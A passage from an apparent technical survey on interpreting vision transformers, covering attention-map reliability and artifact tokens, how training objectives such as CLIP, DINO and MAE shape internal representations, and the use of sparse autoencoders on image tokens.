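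They call the underlying behaviour lazy aggregation. Training on labels rewards the right answer for the whole image, regardless of which tokens carry it. Most patches show background, and attention can move information between any two patches. They propose that the easiest solution is therefore to spread information about the object into the background and collect it from there. In their label-trained model, the score stayed between 42% and 44% throughout training while accuracy climbed. The large norms in DINOv2, by contrast, appear only after about a third of training.

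Two experiments tested the factors in this explanation. Enlarging the patches from 16 to 28 pixels reduced the share of background patches by about 10%. The score rose from 44% to 52%, but accuracy fell from 62% to 55%. Some of the rise may be due to chance, since a randomly chosen patch would also land on the object more often. Limiting attention to local windows in only four layers of a smaller model raised the score from 50.1% to 52.1% and lowered accuracy from 72.3% to 71.7%. This trade-off was milder than the one seen with windows in every layer.

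Similarity to the class token may not be a fair test. Marouani, Siméoni and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting [CLS] and Patch Token Interaction in Vision Transformers*, found that class and patch tokens rely on partly different entries of the vector, and share fewer of them in deeper layers. One entry was large for patches and almost zero for the class token. Such differences affect cosine similarity even if they have nothing to do with the image. The test is easier for the ResNet because its global vector is the average of the patches being compared with it, so patches with strong activations will resemble it almost automatically.

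Yet the readout doesn't seem to explain the whole gap. Shi and colleagues also trained a vision transformer with an averaged readout and used the similarity scores to locate objects. This worked on 15.3% of VOC 2007 images, barely more than the 14.1% for a model with attention pooling.

Their own remedy, LazyStrike, builds each entry of the global vector by averaging that entry over the patches where a smoothing filter changes it least. This raised the share of top patches inside the box from 42.7% to 55.1% for the label-trained model and from 44.5% to 69.7% for DINO, and it also removed the large norms. The smoothing is puzzling because it runs along the entries of a token, whose order is arbitrary. The benefit may come from being selective rather than from the smoothing. In a model trained on captions, averaging all the patches raised the segmentation score on VOC only from 10.7 to 13.5,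 while taking the largest value of each entry raised it to 71.9 and LazyStrike raised it to 75.9.

A high similarity also doesn't show whether information moved from the patch to the class token or from the class token to the patch. The scores are therefore a reason to distrust similarity maps, but they don't directly test attention maps.

### Repairing a model that is already trained

Chen and colleagues add registers to an existing model by self-distillation, in which a model learns from a cleaned-up version of its own output. They start with two copies of the model. The teacher stays frozen, and their shift-and-average method, applied to ten versions of each image, turns its features into a target $F$ with fewer artifacts. The student has 16 new registers and learns to produce $F$ from a single view, with the loss

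$$\mathcal{L} = 1-\cos(F,\hat F) + \mathrm{MSE}(F,\hat F),$$

where $\hat F$ is the student's own patch features and MSE is the mean squared error. Training changes only the registers, the position vectors, the patch-embedding layer and the last attention layer, and needs no labels.

For CLIP's ViT-B/16, the average score on eight tests of text-prompted segmentation rose from 32.2 to 41.9, while the best rival methods reached about 40. DINOv2 gained less, rising from 84.1 to 84.9 with a linear probe on VOC, where the denoising method of Yang and colleagues reached 85.4. Chen and colleagues also found that the irregular tokens in CLIP and OpenCLIP generally had smaller norms than their neighbours, so a search for large norms at the output could miss them.

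The loss covers only patch features, so it does not train the class token to attend to the patches that matter. The experiments measured segmentation and depth, not the faithfulness of attention maps.

Instead of adding registers, Ma and colleagues limit how much patches attend to the class token. In DINOv2-Large, the patches that later became artifact tokens attended unusually strongly to the class token around layers 13 to 15, a few layers before their norms rose sharply. Capping this attention at 0.1 in every layer cut their average norm from 523 to 173, and blocking it cut the norm to 124. The class token's attention to these patches also fell, from 0.286 to 0.115, although the researchers hadn't changed it directly. Copying from the class token therefore helps create artifact tokens. It probably isn't the only cause, because even 124 is more than twice the norm of ordinary background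 patches.

They also measured how well attention maps outline objects. They marked every patch with above-average attention as part of the object and computed the overlap with 4,276 hand-drawn outlines.

| Version of the model | Overlap, DINOv2-Large | Overlap, DINOv2-giant |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 55.2 | 47.4 |
| Trained registers | 52.0 | 61.4 |
| Test-time register | 64.6 | 50.5 |
| Patches blocked from reading the class token | 59.3 | 59.9 |
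| The same, with class-token directions removed from patch values | 61.3 | 68.3 |

Trained registers made the large model's maps slightly worse at outlining objects and the giant model's maps much better. But Lappe and Giese found the weakest connection between patches and output in the giant model with registers. A map can therefore get better at outlining objects while revealing little about how the model reached its output.

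### What to check before showing a map

A sensible first step is to add up how much attention the class token gives to patches, to registers and to itself. In robotics, *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* found this breakdown useful as a routine diagnostic. If the patches receive only a tenth of the attention, the map's caption should include that figure.

The next step is to multiply the weights by the value vectors and compare the patch sum with the full output, including the skip term. This takes a few hundred images, because CKA compares how the two outputs arrange a set of images, and a single cosine similarity can be misleading. Researchers should repeat the comparison for each model, since DINOv2-base passed and DINOv2-giant failed. If the patch sum doesn't match the output, it is better to trace the output back to the input pixels than to use a last-layer map.

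An attention map that passes must still be relevant to the prediction it is used to explain. *DEX-AR* (2026), a method for explaining the words a vision-language model generates, uses gradients, which measure how much a small change in a token's attention would alter the prediction. In its examples, some background tokens attracted strong attention but had almost no gradient for words such as "cat" or "horse". These were only a few pictures, and a gradient doesn't measure the effect of removing a patch.

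Masking parts of the image tests that directly. The researcher hides the patches that are brightest in the attention map, then an equal number of the dimmest, then an equal number chosen at random, and compares how far the predicted class's score falls each time. The hidden patches should be replaced with something the model could have seen in training, such as a plausible background. Otherwise the replacement itself may cause the damage, as it did when Parodi and colleagues set registers to zero. If hiding the bright patches lowers the score no more than hiding random ones, the map doesn't explain the prediction.

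## How does the training objective change what is found inside?

Two models with the same architecture can store information in different tokens and layers because they were trained on different objectives. The training objective defines a loss, the number that training reduces. Only tokens that enter the loss have to hold something useful at the output.

### Labels and captions

With label supervision, the loss is the cross-entropy of the logits $y$. If $c$ is the correct class,

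$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{label}} = -\log\frac{e^{y_c}}{\sum_k e^{y_k}}.$$

In a class-token model, this formula uses only the final class token. Encoding a sofa's colour or a dog's position lowers the loss only if it helps to name the class.

CLIP learns from captions instead of a fixed list of classes. For a batch of $B$ images with their captions, an image encoder produces vectors $u_i$ and a text encoder produces vectors $v_j$, all of length one. Let $s_{ij} = u_i\cdot v_j/\tau$, where $\tau$ is a learned temperature. The loss is

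$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CLIP}} = -\frac{1}{2B}\sum_i\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ij}}}+\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ji}}}\right].$$

The first term of CLIP's loss rewards picking the right caption for an image, and the second rewards picking the right image for a caption. OpenAI used batches of 32,768 pairs, so the model had to tell each image from many others. Visual details help with this mainly if captions tend to mention them.

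SigLIP scores every possible pair separately:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SigLIP}} = -\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i,j}\log\sigma\big(\epsilon_{ij}(t\,u_i\cdot v_j+b)\big).$$

Here $\epsilon_{ij}$ is 1 for a matching pair and −1 otherwise, $\sigma$ is the logistic function, and $t$ and $b$ are learned numbers. For interpretability, SigLIP's attention pooling is probably a bigger difference from CLIP than its loss.

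### Self-distillation

DINO trains a student network to match a teacher network of the same design. The student receives large and small crops of an image, often with altered colours, while the teacher receives only the large ones. Each network turns its class token into a probability distribution over thousands of learned prototypes. If $q$ is the teacher's distribution for one crop and $p$ is the student's for another, the loss is

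$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DINO}} = -\sum_k q_k\log p_k,$$

averaged over pairs of crops. Gradients update only the student. The teacher's weights are a slow running average of the student's. Both networks could reach agreement by giving the same answer for every image, so training also spreads the teacher's outputs across the prototypes.

The student might receive a small crop showing only a dog's ear while the teacher receives a view of the whole dog. The student's class token therefore has to encode what the ear implies about the rest of the image. The original DINO has no loss on patch tokens.

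DINOv2 adds a patch-level loss called iBOT. The student receives a crop in which a learned placeholder replaces some patches, and the teacher receives the same crop intact. Weng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Locality Trade-off in Masked Patch Self-Distillation*, give the loss for one crop with a set $\mathcal{M}$ of hidden patches as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{iBOT}} = -\frac{1}{|\mathcal{M}|}\sum_{r\in\mathcal{M}}\sum_k q_{r,k}\log p_{r,k}.$$

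The target is the teacher's description of patch $r$, not its pixels, so a description that omits exact colours and textures can still give a low loss.

DINOv3 keeps both losses and later adds Gram anchoring, which preserves how similar an image's patches are to one another. Let $X_S$ hold the student's patch features, one per row and each of length one, and let $X_G$ hold those of an earlier copy of the model. The extra loss is

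$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Gram}} = \lVert X_SX_S^\top-X_GX_G^\top\rVert_F^2.$$

Suppose the older copy gives two patches the features (1, 0) and (0, 1), with similarity 0. If the student's features drift to (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8), their similarity becomes 0.96 and the loss is 2 × 0.96² = 1.84. If both original features rotate by 90 degrees instead, their similarity is still 0 and so is the loss. Gram anchoring therefore preserves the similarities between patches but not the directions of their features, so a linear probe or SAE trained before this stage may need retraining afterwards.

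### Reconstructing hidden patches

A masked autoencoder (MAE) hides 75% of the patches. With 196 patches, the encoder processes only the 49 visible ones. A separate decoder receives their final states, along with placeholders for the other 147, and predicts the missing pixels $\hat{x}_r$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MAE}} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{M}|}\sum_{r\in\mathcal{M}}\lVert\hat{x}_r-x_r\rVert^2.$$

*From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) compares masked image modelling to masked language modelling, in which a model such as BERT fills in missing words. The image-modelling loss doesn't use the class token directly, although patches can attend to it.

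BEiT predicts a discrete code for each hidden patch, and SimMIM predicts pixels through a very small output module. Neither has a deep separate decoder, so the last layers of the main network may have to do the decoding.

| Objective | Final states that enter the loss | What they have to match |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | Class token, or pooled patches | The correct class |
| CLIP | Class token | The image's caption |
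| SigLIP | Patches, through attention pooling | The image's caption |
| DINO | Class token | The teacher's output for another crop |
| DINOv2 | Class token and hidden patches | The teacher's outputs |
| DINOv3 | Class token and all patches | The same, plus earlier patch similarities |
| MAE | Visible patches, through the decoder | The pixels of hidden patches |

The table suggests three predictions, which the evidence only partly supports. Training on labels or captions should put global information in the class token and leave the final patch representations unconstrained. Masked reconstruction should produce detailed patch representations and a poor class token. Adding a patch-level loss to self-distillation should preserve more local information.

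### Comparing six models layer by layer

Walmer and colleagues tested all 12 layers of their six ViT-B/16 models on several tasks without any further training. One of the models, MoCo v3, learns to match two altered views of an image and distinguish them from other images. The table gives each model's best score, with the layer that achieved it in brackets.

| Model | ImageNet accuracy, from class token | Tracking objects in video, from patches | Matching points between objects, from patches |
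|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | 83.8% (12) | 0.59 (8) | 28.6% (9) |
| CLIP | 75.8% (12) | 0.60 (9) | 30.7% (8) |
| DINO | 76.1% (12) | 0.60 (12) | 28.3% (9) |
| MoCo v3 | 71.6% (12) | 0.61 (11) | 25.9% (9) |
| MAE | 45.2% (12) | 0.54 (12) | 22.7% (11) |
| BEiT | 26.8% (8) | 0.58 (9) | 24.1% (8) |

The class tokens of MAE and BEiT were the worst for classification, as expected. But MAE's class token still reached 45.2% accuracy, far above the chance level of 0.1%, so it gathers a good deal of global information even though no loss is applied to it directly.

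In models trained with labels or CLIP, the patch tokens were most useful in layers 8 and 9, which fits the idea that the loss leaves their final states unconstrained. DINO fits this idea less well, because it also lacks a patch-level loss, yet its last layer was the best for tracking. Final patch tokens can therefore lose their local content when there is no patch-level loss, but they don't have to.

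Comparing the models with CKA gave a similar result. The final patches of DINO, MoCo v3 and MAE were very similar to one another, while those of the label-trained model and CLIP had little in common. One would expect this if nothing in the last two models' training constrained their final patches.

The class token's attention in later layers also differed between models. In DINO and MoCo v3, it mostly covered the main object. The heads in MAE and BEiT were more varied. In the label-trained model and CLIP, many heads attended to the same few scattered patches, which changed from image to image. Walmer and colleagues suggested that these layers were producing the answer rather than still analysing the scene. The scattered patches look a lot like attention sinks, but the study came out before the first systematic description of artifact tokens.

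### Matching views and filling in patches

*What Do Self-Supervised Vision Transformers Learn?* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2023) compared MoCo v3 with SimMIM, using ViT-B/16 models trained on the same ImageNet images. MoCo v3's later layers attended over longer distances than SimMIM's and gave nearly the same attention map for every patch in the image.

To measure this, the researchers calculated how much the attended token $k$ depends on the attending token $q$:

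$$\mathrm{NMI}(q,k)=\frac{I(q,k)}{\sqrt{H(q)\,H(k)}},$$

where $I$ is mutual information and $H$ is entropy. The score is 0 if every patch has the same attention map and 1 if each patch attends only to itself. In later layers, it was much lower for MoCo v3 than for SimMIM.

When every patch has the same attention map in a head, that head adds the same vector to every patch, as a broadcast sink does. That vector can separate one image from another, but not patches within an image. Subtracting the image's average patch before making a similarity map removes this shared part.

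MoCo v3 relied more on shape, and SimMIM more on texture. Fine-grained noise and altered textures in photographs harmed SimMIM more than MoCo v3. Linear probes for the image's class were more accurate on SimMIM in early layers and on MoCo v3 in later ones. SimMIM's probe accuracy fell towards the end of the network, presumably because its last layers act as a decoder. MAE reduces this problem by using a separate decoder.

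The researchers also trained a model on a weighted sum of the two losses. With a weight of 0.2 on MoCo v3's loss, the combined model's early layers behaved more like SimMIM's and its late layers more like MoCo v3's. Some combinations beat both original models at linear probing and after fine-tuning. The two objectives therefore seem to benefit different parts of the network.

Park and colleagues concluded that contrastive training is poorly suited to tasks that need detailed patches, because masked models detected objects better after fine-tuning. But in the table above, the contrastive model MoCo v3 beat the masked model MAE at tracking without fine-tuning. Fine-tuning can reorganise information that a frozen model holds in an inconvenient form, so results after fine-tuning are weak evidence about what a researcher would find inside the original model.

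### Separating the objective from the data

Public models differ in much more than their training objective. Of the models Walmer and colleagues compared, one learned from ImageNet's labels, which helps explain its lead on that dataset. CLIP learned from 400 million captioned images, while the other four, including DINO and MAE, learned from ImageNet's 1.28 million images without labels. Different training images could therefore explain differences between DINO and CLIP, but not those between DINO and MAE.

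Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Data or Language Supervision*, point out that CLIP processed about 12.8 billion images during training, counting repeats, and DINO about 384 million. To remove this difference, they trained a ViT-B/16 of each kind from scratch on the same 10 million images for 20 epochs, then trained linear probes on each model.

| Images to classify | Public CLIP | Public DINO | Matched CLIP | Matched DINO |
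|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 79.5% | 76.1% | 65.8% | 66.4% |
| Car models | 80.8% | 61.2% | 74.7% | 54.1% |
| Bird species | 74.9% | 71.0% | 52.3% | 43.0% |
| Flowers | 89.7% | 83.2% | 78.7% | 80.7% |

CLIP's lead on ImageNet disappeared, so it probably came from the data or the longer training. Its lead of about 20 percentage points on cars remained, which suggests that captions caused it. Captions often name a car's make and model, while matching two crops of a car doesn't require knowing either. But DINO was slightly better on flowers, so captions don't improve every fine distinction.

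Liu and colleagues also looked for pairs of images whose cosine similarity was above 0.8 in one matched model and below 0.5 in the other. CLIP tended to group images that showed the same kind of object or contained the same writing. DINO grouped images with similar colours and styles. It is a little surprising that DINO keeps more colour information than CLIP does, because DINO's training usually alters colours at random, which should make colour less useful.

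That result doesn't contradict the finding that MoCo v3 relies on shape, because Park and colleagues compared MoCo v3 with a masked model. Descriptions such as "shape-based" or "low-level" depend on which model is used for comparison.

Replacing CLIP's loss with SigLIP's made little difference in the matched experiment. With each encoder attached to a language model, average accuracy was 41.4% for CLIP's loss and 40.8% for SigLIP's. Larger differences between the public models may therefore come from their data or pooling.

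### Does a patch-level loss keep local information?

Weng and colleagues trained DINO with and without iBOT on ImageNet for 300 epochs at four model sizes, keeping the other settings the same at each size. The version with iBOT also computed its class-token loss from partly hidden images, so the comparison can't fully separate the effect of the patch-level loss from that of hiding patches.

They measured two kinds of local information. The first was appearance, meaning how well a linear model could recover a patch's colours, edges and textures from its token. To measure the second, correspondence, they cut out and enlarged a tenth of an image, then checked whether each patch in the cut-out was most similar to a patch from the corresponding part of the original. Random matching would succeed about 10% of the time.

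iBOT improved classification, segmentation and object detection at every size, but its effect on local information depended on the size of the model.

| Model | Change in final-layer matching with iBOT | Appearance in the final layer |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-Small | −11.8 points | Mostly preserved |
| ViT-Base | −16.9 points | Mostly preserved |
| ViT-Large | +3.3 points | Worse on all six measures |
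| ViT-Huge | +4.0 points | Worse on all six measures |

A patch-level loss doesn't reliably preserve local detail. In the smaller models, a token still showed what its patch looked like but was harder to match to the right place. In the larger models, matching improved, but colours and textures became harder to recover. A clear similarity map therefore doesn't guarantee that the tokens retain fine detail, and recovering colour with a linear probe is weak evidence that patches will match correctly.

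The appearance test detects only information that a linear model can recover, so the larger models may still encode the missing textures in a more complicated form.

### Training length and Gram anchoring

Longer training can change a model's internals even when the objective stays the same. *DINOv3* reports that ImageNet accuracy kept rising during a very long run of the 7-billion-parameter model, but segmentation performance began to fall after about 200,000 steps and ended below its early level. Over the same period, patch representations became more similar to the class token and to those of unrelated patches, although their norms stayed stable.

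The team added Gram anchoring after a million training steps, and segmentation improved within the next 10,000. A copy of the model from step 100,000 worked about as well for the reference as one from step 200,000. A copy from step one million worked worse, presumably because its patch similarities had already deteriorated.

Weng and colleagues tested how much the reference matters by anchoring the model to either an earlier copy trained with iBOT or a copy trained with DINO alone. In ViT-Base, final-layer matching was 24.8% without anchoring, 30.1% with the iBOT reference and 40.8% with the DINO reference. Since iBOT had lowered matching by 16.9 points, DINO alone must have scored about 41.7%, so the DINO reference recovered nearly all of the loss.

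In ViT-Large, the DINO reference model made appearance easier to recover but reduced matching accuracy. The effect of Gram anchoring on local information therefore depends on the size of the model and on what the reference model had preserved.

Training length also affects where features appear. In *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training*, Järve, Khajuria and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on the class token at many layers and stages of training. They counted a feature as migrating if it became easiest to detect at a different layer. Most migration happened early in training, and features moved to earlier layers more often than to deeper ones. Dataset size made little difference to most of their measures.

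The study matched features across stages by whether they were active on the same images, so two features for things that usually appear together, such as cows and grass, could be mistaken for one. Still, the result is a reason not to attribute every difference between a fully trained model and one stopped early to the training objective.

The smaller public DINOv3 models learned by imitating the 7-billion-parameter model, so their features may reflect what the large model learned rather than what its training objective would produce in a small model.

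### Features that recur and features that don't

Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for shared features by training one dictionary on the final layers of DINOv2, SigLIP and a label-trained vision transformer. At each step, an encoder turned one model's state into a few active features out of 6,144. Separate decoders then used those same features to reconstruct the states of all three models:

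$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{j=1}^{3}\lVert A^{(j)}-\Psi^{(i)}(A^{(i)})\,D^{(j)}\rVert_F.$$

Here $A^{(j)}$ holds the states of model $j$, $\Psi^{(i)}$ is the encoder for the model chosen at that step, and $D^{(j)}$ is the decoder for model $j$.

If $p_i$ is the share of a feature's activity that comes from model $i$, its normalised entropy is

$$H = -\frac{1}{\log 3}\sum_{i=1}^{3}p_i\log p_i.$$

The entropy is 1 if the feature is active equally often in all three models, 0.63 if it is active equally often in two and never in the third, and 0 if it is active in only one. More than 1,000 features had an entropy close to 1. Another group had values around 0.6, and very few were near 0.

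Features can be active equally often but on different patches, so the researchers also measured how often they were active on the same patches. For the 100 or so most important features, 50% to 80% of activations matched across all three models. These shared features included colours, curves, thin wiry objects, dog faces and groups of animal faces. Agreement across the wider dictionary was lower, and lowest for DINOv2.

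These results probably overstate how much the models share, because the loss favours features that help to reconstruct activations from all three models. Thasarathan and colleagues also found that shared features tended to be more important, with a correlation of 0.89 among features that were often active in all three models. But they measured importance from a feature's average activation, which tends to be higher for features that are active more often, so some of the correlation comes from the measure itself.

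SAEs trained separately on each model provide a check on the shared dictionary. Only 23% of the dictionary's features had a close match in SigLIP's own SAE, 26% in DINOv2's and 38% in the label-trained model's. The most widely shared features matched more often.

The few features specific to SigLIP included some that responded both to a thing and to its written name. Similarly, in the matched comparison, CLIP grouped images by the writing in them. When Liu and colleagues attached their matched encoders to a language model, CLIP also scored 7.5 percentage points higher on questions about text in images. The two studies agree despite using different methods, and the matched one ruled out differences in the images as the cause, so captions probably cause models to learn features for text.

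Features specific to DINOv2 responded to converging lines, tilted views and surfaces at different depths. Thasarathan and colleagues attributed them to DINOv2's training objective of matching crops and predicting hidden patches. This is plausible but untested, because DINOv2 also had different training data, which could also explain them. They searched only final layers. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* describes features for vanishing points in middle layers, so other models might have similar features that are no longer present at the output.

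*Into the Rabbit Hull* uses an SAE with 32,000 features to study in more detail one model, a base-sized DINOv2 with registers. To find which features a task uses, the researchers multiplied each feature's average activation by its effect on a linear probe for that task. The top 50 features for segmentation all followed the edges of objects. Most of the important features for depth responded to perspective lines, shadows or changes in texture.

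For several ImageNet classes, one of the three most important features was active everywhere except on the object. It disappeared when the researchers removed the object from the image, so it wasn't simply detecting background. A heat map of such a feature would seem to show that the probe relied on the background.

Only one feature was active exclusively on the class token, while hundreds were active only on registers. The class token therefore seems to share nearly all its features with other tokens, even though DINOv2 has a separate loss for it. The class token made up only one in 261 of the SAE's training tokens, so features specific to it would have done little to reduce the SAE's training loss. But registers made up only four in 261, so rarity doesn't explain the whole difference.

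### Choosing a method to suit the objective

Patches from a few layers before the end are usually better than final-layer patches for studying local content in a label-trained model or CLIP, since they did best at tracking and matching.

The objective also affects where researchers can find names for features. They can use a label-trained model's classes, or any caption with CLIP and SigLIP, but DINO models need an outside source such as labelled images or CLIP's vocabulary. DINOv3 was aligned with text after training, so captions can be used with it too, but a good match with a caption doesn't show that language shaped the feature.

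To use activation patching in a DINO model, a researcher has to choose an output to measure, such as a probe's score or the change in the final class token. The choice matters because an intervention that barely affects classification can still disrupt matching between image patches.

Unlike the other models, MAE outputs reconstructed pixels, so if the decoder is available, a researcher can change an internal state and see how those pixels change. This could reveal details that have no name, although the decoder fills in missing content and may hide some of the effect. The class token is a poor starting point for interpreting masked-image models. In BEiT and SimMIM, the last layer is also a poor one, because middle layers may hold more information about the image as a whole.

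## Do sparse autoencoders work on image tokens?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns features from a model's internal states, so unlike a linear probe, it doesn't require a researcher to choose the concepts in advance. Several results above depend on SAEs, including the curve detectors and the lighting features on registers. The method transfers to images, and people find SAE features easier to interpret than single neurons in every layer of a vision transformer. But an SAE can get excellent scores on the standard metrics while capturing little of the image, and the names given to features are less certain than in language.

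### What carries over unchanged

An SAE turns a token's state $x$, with $d$ entries, into a much longer list of activations $z$ and then rebuilds the state from them:

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{enc}(x-b)\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}\,z + b.$$

TopK keeps the $k$ largest activations and sets the rest to zero. Each column of $W_{dec}$ is one feature's direction, and training minimises the squared error $\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2$. An older version replaces TopK with a ReLU and adds a penalty $\lambda\lVert z\rVert_1$ on the sum of the activations, so the number of active features can vary between tokens. Both versions are computed the same way whether $x$ came from a word or a patch.

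The relation between an SAE's size and its error seems to carry over too. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* fitted a formula from language models, in which $f$ is the number of features:

$$L(f,k) = e^{\alpha+\beta_k\ln k+\beta_f\ln f+\gamma\ln k\,\ln f} + e^{\zeta+\eta\ln k}.$$

The formula explained at least 99% of the variation in loss in every layer of a supervised model, CLIP and DINOv2. Its six free parameters make a good fit easier, but researchers can still use it to choose an SAE's size before training a large one. Deeper layers generally needed more active features or a larger dictionary, except for the last two layers.

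### Which tokens to train on

The simplest choice is to train one SAE on all the tokens. Lim, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse autoencoders reveal selective remapping of visual concepts during adaptation*, trained PatchSAE on the class token and all 196 patch tokens from layer 11 of CLIP's ViT-B/16, with 49,152 features. Because both kinds of token share the same set of features, a researcher can check whether a feature found on a patch also appears on the class token. But the class token supplies only 0.5% of the training data, so learning features specific to it reduces the training loss only slightly.

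Joseph and colleagues released more than 80 SAEs for CLIP and DINO with their Prisma toolkit, including separate CLIP sets for class tokens, patch tokens and both together. The class token changes far more with depth than patches do. In the SAEs trained on all tokens, it activated about 27 features in layer 1 of CLIP's ViT-B/32 and 1,189 in layer 11, counting layers from zero. The class token starts out identical for every image, so the SAEs have little to describe in early layers. In the SAEs trained on class tokens alone, only 3% of features were ever active in layer 1, but nearly all were in layer 10.

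Joseph and colleagues report the opposite trend for patches and suggest that information is moving to the class token, but their figures fit this trend only loosely. The share of features in use was 45% in layer 1, 100% in layer 10 and 56% in layer 11, and the sparsity penalty ranged from $10^{-12}$ to $10^{-4}$ across these layers.

Training an SAE on class tokens alone can be enough for questions about whole images. Oh, Shin and Kim (2026), in *Sparsity as a Key*, trained a TopK SAE on a classifier's class tokens and took the 5% of features with the highest average activation for each ImageNet class. These sets hardly overlapped between classes. Images from outside the training classes activated the features of the class the model wrongly predicted, but more weakly, so they could be detected. The low overlap is weaker evidence for the SAE than it might seem, because the classifier's training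 had already pushed the classes apart in this token.

Patches are needed to study where something is in the image. Neighbouring patches are often alike, so sampling only some of them can save a lot of computation. Ro and colleagues used four patches per image in their study of local and global features.

### How many features does a patch need?

SAEs for GPT-2 small, a language model whose tokens also have 768 entries, typically activate 12 to 74 features per token. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (Joseph, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) found 300 to 700 active features per patch in CLIP, with more in the centre of the image than at the edges. The table adds some of Prisma's results and, for comparison, a GPT-2 result from *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026).

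| Tokens | Type of SAE | Active features per token | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, middle layer | TopK | 64 | 99.6% |
| CLIP patches, layer 6 | ReLU | 1,007 | 99% |
| CLIP patches, layer 10 | ReLU | 89 | 72% |
| CLIP class token, layer 11 | ReLU | 386 | 65% |
| CLIP class token, layer 11 | TopK | 64 | 84% |
| DINO class and patch tokens, layer 6 | ReLU | 962 | 99% |

Joseph and colleagues suggest that images may be denser than text. They add that CLIP's ViT-B/32 has only about 50 tokens, compared with 1,024 for GPT-2, so each token may have to carry more information. Both explanations are plausible, but judging by the table, the training method may also contribute. On the same class tokens, the ReLU version used six times as many features as TopK and explained less. Using 1,007 active features to describe a 768-entry vector is hardly sparse, since 768 independent directions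 can reproduce any such vector exactly.

The GPT-2 figure also makes the SAE look better than it is, because one direction holds 97% of the variance in that layer. The SAE explains only about 86% of the remaining variance. That is close to the 84% for CLIP's class token with the same number of active features, although the CLIP dictionary is 16 times larger. The gap between images and text may therefore be much smaller than the difference in raw counts.

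A low limit on active features per token also has drawbacks. Joseph and colleagues saw features with several unrelated meanings even with a limit of 64 or 128, and they suspect that images need more. Some information may not be sparse at all. *Into the Rabbit Hull* describes persistent position features in DINOv2 that look like a dense signal inside the sparse code.

### When a few tokens dominate the error

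Squared error grows with the square of a token's norm, so artifact tokens and registers can dominate the training of an SAE. In DINOv2-giant, artifact tokens make up about 2% of patches. SINDER reports average norms of 434 for artifact tokens and 57.6 for ordinary ones, which means artifact tokens account for roughly 58% of the total squared norm.

In a toy example, an artifact token is (100, −100, 3, −3) and an ordinary token is (0, 0, 3, −3), where only the last two entries depend on the image. An SAE reproduces the two huge entries perfectly and outputs zero for everything else. The table shows how good its reconstruction appears after three ways of preparing the tokens.

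| Preparation | Squared length (artifact, ordinary) | Squared error (artifact, ordinary) | Share explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20,018 and 18 | 18 and 18 | 99.8% |
| Divide each token by its standard deviation | 4 and 4 | 0.004 and 4 | 50% |
| Remove the direction (1, −1, 0, 0) | 18 and 18 | 18 and 18 | 0% |

The SAE has captured nothing about the image in any of the three cases, but only the last score shows this. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* normalised each token, as in the middle row. This gives ordinary patches their proper weight, but the image content of the artifact token then has almost no effect on the loss.

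Delisle and Tan propose removing the direction. They find the first principal component, the direction along which the states vary most, train the SAE on what remains and add the component back afterwards. If that direction holds a share $w$ of the variance, the unexplained fraction splits into

$$U_{total} = w\,U_{1} + (1-w)\,U_{rest}.$$

SAEs reconstruct the main direction almost perfectly, so nearly all of their error lies outside it. If the main direction holds a fraction $w$ of the variance and an SAE leaves a fraction $U_{total}$ of all variance unexplained, then the unexplained fraction outside the main direction, $U_{rest}$, is about $U_{total}/(1-w)$. In the language model Qwen-2.5-7B, an SAE that explained 99.96% of the variance missed 33% of the variance outside the main direction.

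The problem is probably milder in vision transformers. If the main direction held 58% of the variance in DINOv2-giant, a reported 5% of total variance unexplained would mean that about 12% of the variance outside that direction was unexplained. This estimate is rough, but researchers can measure the direction's share of the variance before training an autoencoder.

Researchers can also exclude the high-norm tokens. In Llama-3.1-8B, excluding the first token cut the main direction's share from 97% to 3%, though in Qwen it stayed at 99.7%. Registers are as easy to exclude as a first token, but artifact tokens have to be located in each image. Training a separate SAE for each kind of token, as Varma and colleagues did, prevents one group from dominating another but makes it harder to compare features between groups.

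### 6,600 features rated and labelled by people

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* reports the largest hand-labelling effort. The researchers kept only SAEs that left less than 15% of the squared length unexplained. They drew 640 displays per layer from a mixture of features and neurons and rated each as interpretable (1), possibly interpretable (0.5) or not interpretable (0), without knowing whether it showed a feature or a neuron.

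People who work on interpretability may be too ready to see patterns, so the researchers also recruited 16 students with no specialist knowledge of the field. Each student spent about two hours on the same task. Both groups rated features well above neurons in every layer.

Scores were lowest in the middle layers for both kinds of unit. Early features respond to simple things such as colours and lines, late ones often respond to objects, and many in between respond to something more abstract. A low score could therefore mean that a feature mixes several meanings, or that it has one meaning that people struggle to recognise. The ratings also measure only whether someone saw a pattern, so a highly rated feature may not actually follow the pattern people saw.

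The researchers annotated 200 features per layer and checked one another's interpretations. Their categories included line, shape, colour, texture, object, background, position, mixed meanings and features they could not interpret. One feature in layer 5 responded to the foreheads of many different animals.

The displays showed the images and patches that most activated each feature, along with the class names. The patches help most with early features, which may fire in only one patch of an image. The full image becomes more useful in later layers, because a patch of brown fur alone could indicate a feature for fur, dogs or foreheads.

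### Naming features without a vocabulary

Lim and colleagues narrow down what a feature might mean with simple statistics: how often it is active, how strongly, and how varied the labels of its top images are. If $p_c$ is the share of the activation that comes from class $c$, the label entropy is

$$H = -\sum_c p_c\ln p_c.$$

The entropy is zero if all of a feature's top images belong to one class. A feature with high entropy can still be meaningful. If its top images were split evenly among ten dog breeds, the entropy would be 2.3, but "dog" might be a good name for the feature. In PatchSAE, some high-entropy features captured a shared visual style, while others, mostly ones that fired rarely and weakly, had no clear meaning. Another feature responded to the printed word "milk", which a list of object classes would have missed.

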